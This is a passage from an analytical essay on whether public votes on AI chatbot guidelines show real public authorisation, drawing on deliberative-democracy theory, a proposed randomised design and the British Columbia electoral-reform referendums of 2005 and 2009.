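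Whether approval shows that a policy serves people's interests depends on what counts as an interest. Some theorists define interests as the preferences people express, in which case an approval rate is decent evidence. Others apply an objective standard, under which a popular rule about treating burns could go against the interests of the people who voted for it.

### What would the public think if it knew more?

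Few people have settled views on chatbot rules, so their first reaction may not be the opinion a policy should represent. The political scientist James Fishkin developed the Deliberative Poll for this problem. A random sample of citizens receives balanced information, discusses the issue, and answers a survey. Fishkin argues that the result shows what the whole public would think if it had the same opportunity. If he is right, a well-informed generation sample could be a better guide to the public's considered views than a fresh sample that is new to the topic.

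Lafont (2017), in *Can Democracy be Deliberative & Participatory?*, objects that a group can't be both a mirror of the public and a filter for its opinions. A random sample mirrors the public at the start. Deliberation then changes the participants' minds, as intended, so by the end their views differ from the rest of the public's.

Suppose 60% of the group end up supporting a rule and 40% oppose it. An outsider has no reason to assume she would have joined the 60%, because the 40% heard the same evidence and arguments. She could read the arguments and decide for herself, but then she would be trusting her own judgment rather than the group's.

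A defender of Fishkin's view can answer that a company has to choose some rule, and that an informed majority is a better guide than an uninformed one. This is a good reason to give the informed result more weight, but it doesn't justify telling people outside the deliberating group that they have agreed to it. Lafont objects to letting such groups make binding decisions, but supports using their conclusions to challenge public opinion and reopen a debate.

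The objection also weakens as agreement grows. If 95% of a random sample came to accept one view, most people outside the sample probably would have too, although none of them could be sure that they personally would have.

The AI projects are further from Fishkin's ideal than this argument assumes. Most recruited from opt-in panels, and their discussions were shallow. McKinney and Chwalisz, in *Five dimensions of scaling democratic deliberation* (2025), argue that deliberation requires people to give reasons and listen to one another. They describe adding and voting on short statements online as closer to "opinion-mapping". A collective dialogue requires more thought, but it still isn't a conversation.

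### Two explanations for a low approval rate

Suppose 90% of the generation sample approve of a set of guidelines, but only 55% of a new sample do. The generation sample may have been unusual, in which case the guidelines don't represent the public. Or the new respondents may know less, and would have approved if they had learned what the first group learned.

The two approval rates can't settle this. The missing figure is the approval rate among new people who go through the same learning and discussion before they vote. With g for approval in the generation sample, f for approval in the ordinary fresh sample and d for approval among these informed newcomers,

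g − f = (g − d) + (d − f)

The first bracket is the gap that remains when both groups are informed. It reflects differences between the groups, including any chance fit between the text and the first group. The second bracket is the effect of information and discussion. If d is 85%, information and discussion account for 30 of the 35 points. If d is 60%, they account for only five, and the guidelines have a serious problem.

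To measure d, researchers could assign new respondents at random to four groups:

| Group | What people receive before voting |
|---|---|
| 1 | The guidelines alone |
| 2 | The guidelines, balanced information and a discussion |
| 3 | The guidelines, and an account of who wrote them and how those people voted |
| 4 | Everything that groups 2 and 3 receive |

Groups 1 and 2 give estimates of f and d, respectively. Comparing groups 1 and 3 shows how much people defer to the authors. With 300 people in each group, the margin of error on the difference between two groups is at most about eight points, which is small enough to distinguish 85% from 60%.

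Opponents of the guidelines should write the case against them, or the information may simply promote the guidelines. The researchers should also collect votes from people who drop out of the discussion, because those who stay are probably more interested in the subject.

A test in Oregon came close to this design. *Can Deliberative Minipublics Address the Cognitive Challenges of Democratic Citizenship?* (Warren and Gastil, 2015) describes a panel of 24 voters who spent five days in 2010 studying a proposal for mandatory minimum prison sentences. The panel voted 21 to 3 against it and wrote a one-page statement for other voters. In an online experiment, about two-thirds of the people who hadn't read the statement supported the proposal, compared with 40% of those who had.

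The statement contained the panel's findings, arguments on both sides and the panel's vote. Readers may have learned from the findings and arguments, or they may have followed the 21 panelists' vote, and the experiment can't separate the two. The experiment also shows that a high approval rate can depend on a lack of information, so informed newcomers might like a popular chatbot policy less than uninformed ones do.

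### British Columbia votes twice

Electoral reform in British Columbia, Canada, was a real test of whether the public would approve what a small group of citizens recommended. In 2003 the provincial government set up a citizens' assembly with one randomly selected man and one randomly selected woman from each of 79 electoral districts, two First Nations members and a chair. The government asked the assembly whether the province should change how it elects its legislature.

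The members of British Columbia's Citizens' Assembly on Electoral Reform voted 146 to 7 for the single transferable vote (STV) after almost ten months of study, debate and public hearings (*Assembly's recommendation to B.C*, 2004). Under STV, voters rank the candidates and each district elects several representatives, which brings a party's share of seats closer to its share of votes.

The proposal then went to the public in a referendum, where it needed 60% of all votes and a majority in at least 60% of the districts to bind the government. The referendum figures come from Elections BC's *Chief Electoral Officer Announces Results of the Referendum on Electoral Reform* (2005) and *Statement of Votes* (2010).

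| Vote | Support for STV | Districts with a majority for STV |
|---|---|---|
| Citizens' assembly, October 2004 | 95% (146 of 153) | Does not apply |
| Referendum, May 2005 | 57.69% | 77 of 79 |
| Referendum, May 2009 | 39.09% | 8 of 85 |

In 2005, most voters approved the new system, with majorities in almost every part of the province. Their approval did not authorise the change, so the government was still free to keep the old system.

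Both explanations for low approval could account for the gap of nearly 38 points between the assembly and the public in 2005. *The 2005 and 2009 Referenda on Voting System Change in British Columbia* (Pilon, 2010) cites a survey in which over half of those who voted against STV said they did so because they didn't feel knowledgeable. The government had spent $5.5 million on the assembly but allocated only $800,000 to advertising and communication about the referendum.

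However, *Second Thoughts on the First Citizens Assemblies* (French, 2012), a review of two books on the Canadian assemblies, reports that only about 6% of registered voters responded to the invitation to take part. People willing to spend months of weekends studying electoral systems may have been unusually keen to change their own. The members also knew almost nothing about the subject at first, so the experts who taught them may have influenced the result, although the researchers who studied the assemblies saw no bias in the teaching.

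Many voters in 2005 seem to have judged the assembly that wrote the proposal instead of the proposal itself. Carty, Cutler and Fournier (2009), in *Who Killed BC-STV?*, report that voters who knew about the assembly were far more likely to vote yes. Some of them may have already favoured reform, which would explain why they had heard of the assembly. But Warren and Gastil think that many people who knew little about STV sensibly relied on a group of ordinary citizens who had studied it. They regard a decision to trust someone as a judgment that people can make well or badly.

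This partly answers Lafont. Outsiders have no duty to defer to an assembly, but they may have good reasons to. Their trust, though, seems to depend on whether they expect to like the decision. In a survey experiment in Western Europe, Pilet and colleagues (2020) found that support for citizens' assemblies rose when respondents knew that their fellow citizens shared their opinion on some issues. In a study of how the losing side reacts to an assembly's decision, Blais and colleagues also cite evidence that public support for deciding by deliberation depends partly on the outcome.

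By 2009 the assembly's influence had almost disappeared, and support for practically the same proposal had fallen by nearly 19 points. Voters scored slightly higher on a short test about STV than in 2005, though still a poor 2.5 out of 6, so ignorance can't explain the fall. The biggest change was among supporters of the governing Liberal party. They had split evenly on STV in 2005, but only one in five voted for it in 2009, after becoming more positive about a system that gives one party a majority.

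The ballot also changed, from a yes-or-no question on STV "as recommended by the Citizens' Assembly" in 2005 to a choice between STV and the existing system in 2009. Carty and colleagues can explain about two-thirds of the fall in support by other causes, and the new wording may have contributed to the remaining drop of around six points. Agreement bias could have inflated the 2005 result, because only that ballot let voters support STV by saying yes.

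An opinion poll six weeks before the second referendum gave little sign of the defeat. Ipsos' *No BC-STV Survey* (2009) questioned 800 adults and found that 43% preferred STV and 41% the existing system. Only 40% knew that a referendum was coming. Respondents in an approval check similarly give an opinion on something they may never have heard of, before anyone has campaigned against it.

Nobody asked a second, equally well-informed group of citizens to vote on STV, so the case can't show how much of the 2005 gap came from the assembly's membership and how much from the public's lack of information. It does show that approval of a text can fall sharply in four years even when the text hardly changes and people know about as much as before. In Ontario, a similar assembly proposed a different system, and only 37% of voters supported it in 2007.

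### Three standards and a minority that always loses

When informed people still disagree, someone has to decide what counts as enough support. Majority approval, bridging support and a slate can each produce a different result from the same votes.

Suppose 100 people vote on what a chatbot should do when an adult asks whether to move away from ageing parents. Seventy-five belong to communities where people usually make such decisions alone, and 25 to communities where families make them together. Everyone supports exactly one of the first two policies below, and some also support the third.

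| Policy | Support among the 75 | Support among the 25 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help users decide for themselves | 69 | 1 | 70 |
| Urge users to decide with their family | 6 | 24 | 30 |
| Ask how the family makes decisions, then advise | 45 | 15 | 60 |

The first policy wins under majority approval, with 70%. If questions about money, marriage and childcare all split people in the same way, the same 30% will lose every time. Each winning policy will still have 70% approval, and readers can't tell from that figure that the same people keep losing.

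The third policy has the highest bridging support, which is a policy's lowest approval rate in any group. It scores 60%, compared with 4% for the first policy and 8% for the second. But if the organisers compare only age and gender groups, and both communities have the same mix of ages and genders, the first policy will score about 70% in every group and win.

Bridging support can also give a minority too much power. If none of the 25 would accept the third policy, its score would fall to zero and the second policy would win with 8%, although 70 of the 100 people oppose it. The organisers could prevent this by also requiring an overall majority, but then only the first policy would qualify and the 25 would lose again.

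British Columbia's double threshold combined an overall target with limited protection for districts that disagreed. If the government had required a majority in *every* district, two of the 79 could have blocked STV in 2005 even if it had won 60% of the votes.

A slate of four statements assigns 25 people to each one. BJR protects any group that large if its members agree on a better statement, so the slate could contain three versions of the first policy and one of the second. That would give 95 of the 100 people a statement they support. But the chatbot has to give one answer, and if the company makes the first policy the default, 30 people will get a chatbot they don't want, including 25 who felt well represented by the slate. A parliament elected by proportional representation has the same difficulty, because it can seat every party but has to pass one law.

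A company could let users choose how its chatbot behaves. OpenAI acknowledges that no single default will satisfy everyone, and suggests that future work could define several defaults for people with different values. Letting users choose would suit the question about ageing parents, where the user knows the family. It wouldn't settle whether a chatbot should write political propaganda, because the people who receive the propaganda don't control the sender's settings. Someone also has to choose the default for users who never open the settings menu.

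### Who decides what the public gets to decide?

Organisers influence the result before anyone votes. British Columbia's government limited the assembly to electoral systems, set the 60% threshold, and controlled the budget for informing voters. Pilon considers these choices a way to obstruct reform and says that the threshold had no compelling legal or historical precedent. Other scholars whom Pilon cites doubt that the government intended the referendum to fail, but the threshold still decided the outcome in 2005.

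The organisers of AI projects have at least as much control. Konya and colleagues chose the topics, the experts and the final clauses. OpenAI selected the prompts for its 2025 survey and reviewed the resulting proposals internally, weighing them against its safety policy, product changes already under way, and risks that participants couldn't see, such as mass manipulation. It also says that public input is less likely to change rules that rank higher in the Model Spec's order of authority, which are the rules that take precedence when instructions conflict.

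There are good reasons for some of this. A participant who judges one political message at a time can't see what happens when a model writes a million of them, and a company shouldn't adopt a dangerous rule because it is popular. But if the company can decline any result, the public is only giving advice. McKinney and Chwalisz, who note that critics call public deliberation "tokenistic" when it has little effect on decisions, recommend making it a permanent part of how an institution decides.

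Accountability is similarly limited. The political theorist Jane Mansbridge distinguishes punishing representatives from requiring them to explain themselves, and explanations can be one-way or part of a two-way exchange. OpenAI explained which changes it adopted and which it didn't, but the explanation was one-way. Dissatisfied users can punish a company by switching to a competitor, but people who are affected by its chatbot without using it can't.

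Defenders of public input can reply that the usual alternative is for a company's staff to write the rules alone, which gives the public even less say. Lafont concedes a similar point about politics, writing that nobody disputes that randomly selected citizens are more representative than judges, experts or political elites. Even volunteers on a survey platform probably have more varied lives and opinions than an AI company's policy team.

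This is a strong argument for consulting the public, but it shows at most that consultation is better than nothing, not that the public has authorised the result. Lafont also warns that when a group resembles the public, its differences from the public can be harder to notice. A company that advertises publicly approved rules might face fewer questions about them than one that admits its staff wrote them.

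A company could bring approval closer to authorisation by committing to act on the result before the vote is held. British Columbia's government announced the thresholds in advance and said it would introduce legislation if voters approved STV. An AI company could likewise publish the question, the level of support required and any grounds on which it might refuse, and have an independent body run the vote. OpenAI made no such commitment with its 2023 grants.
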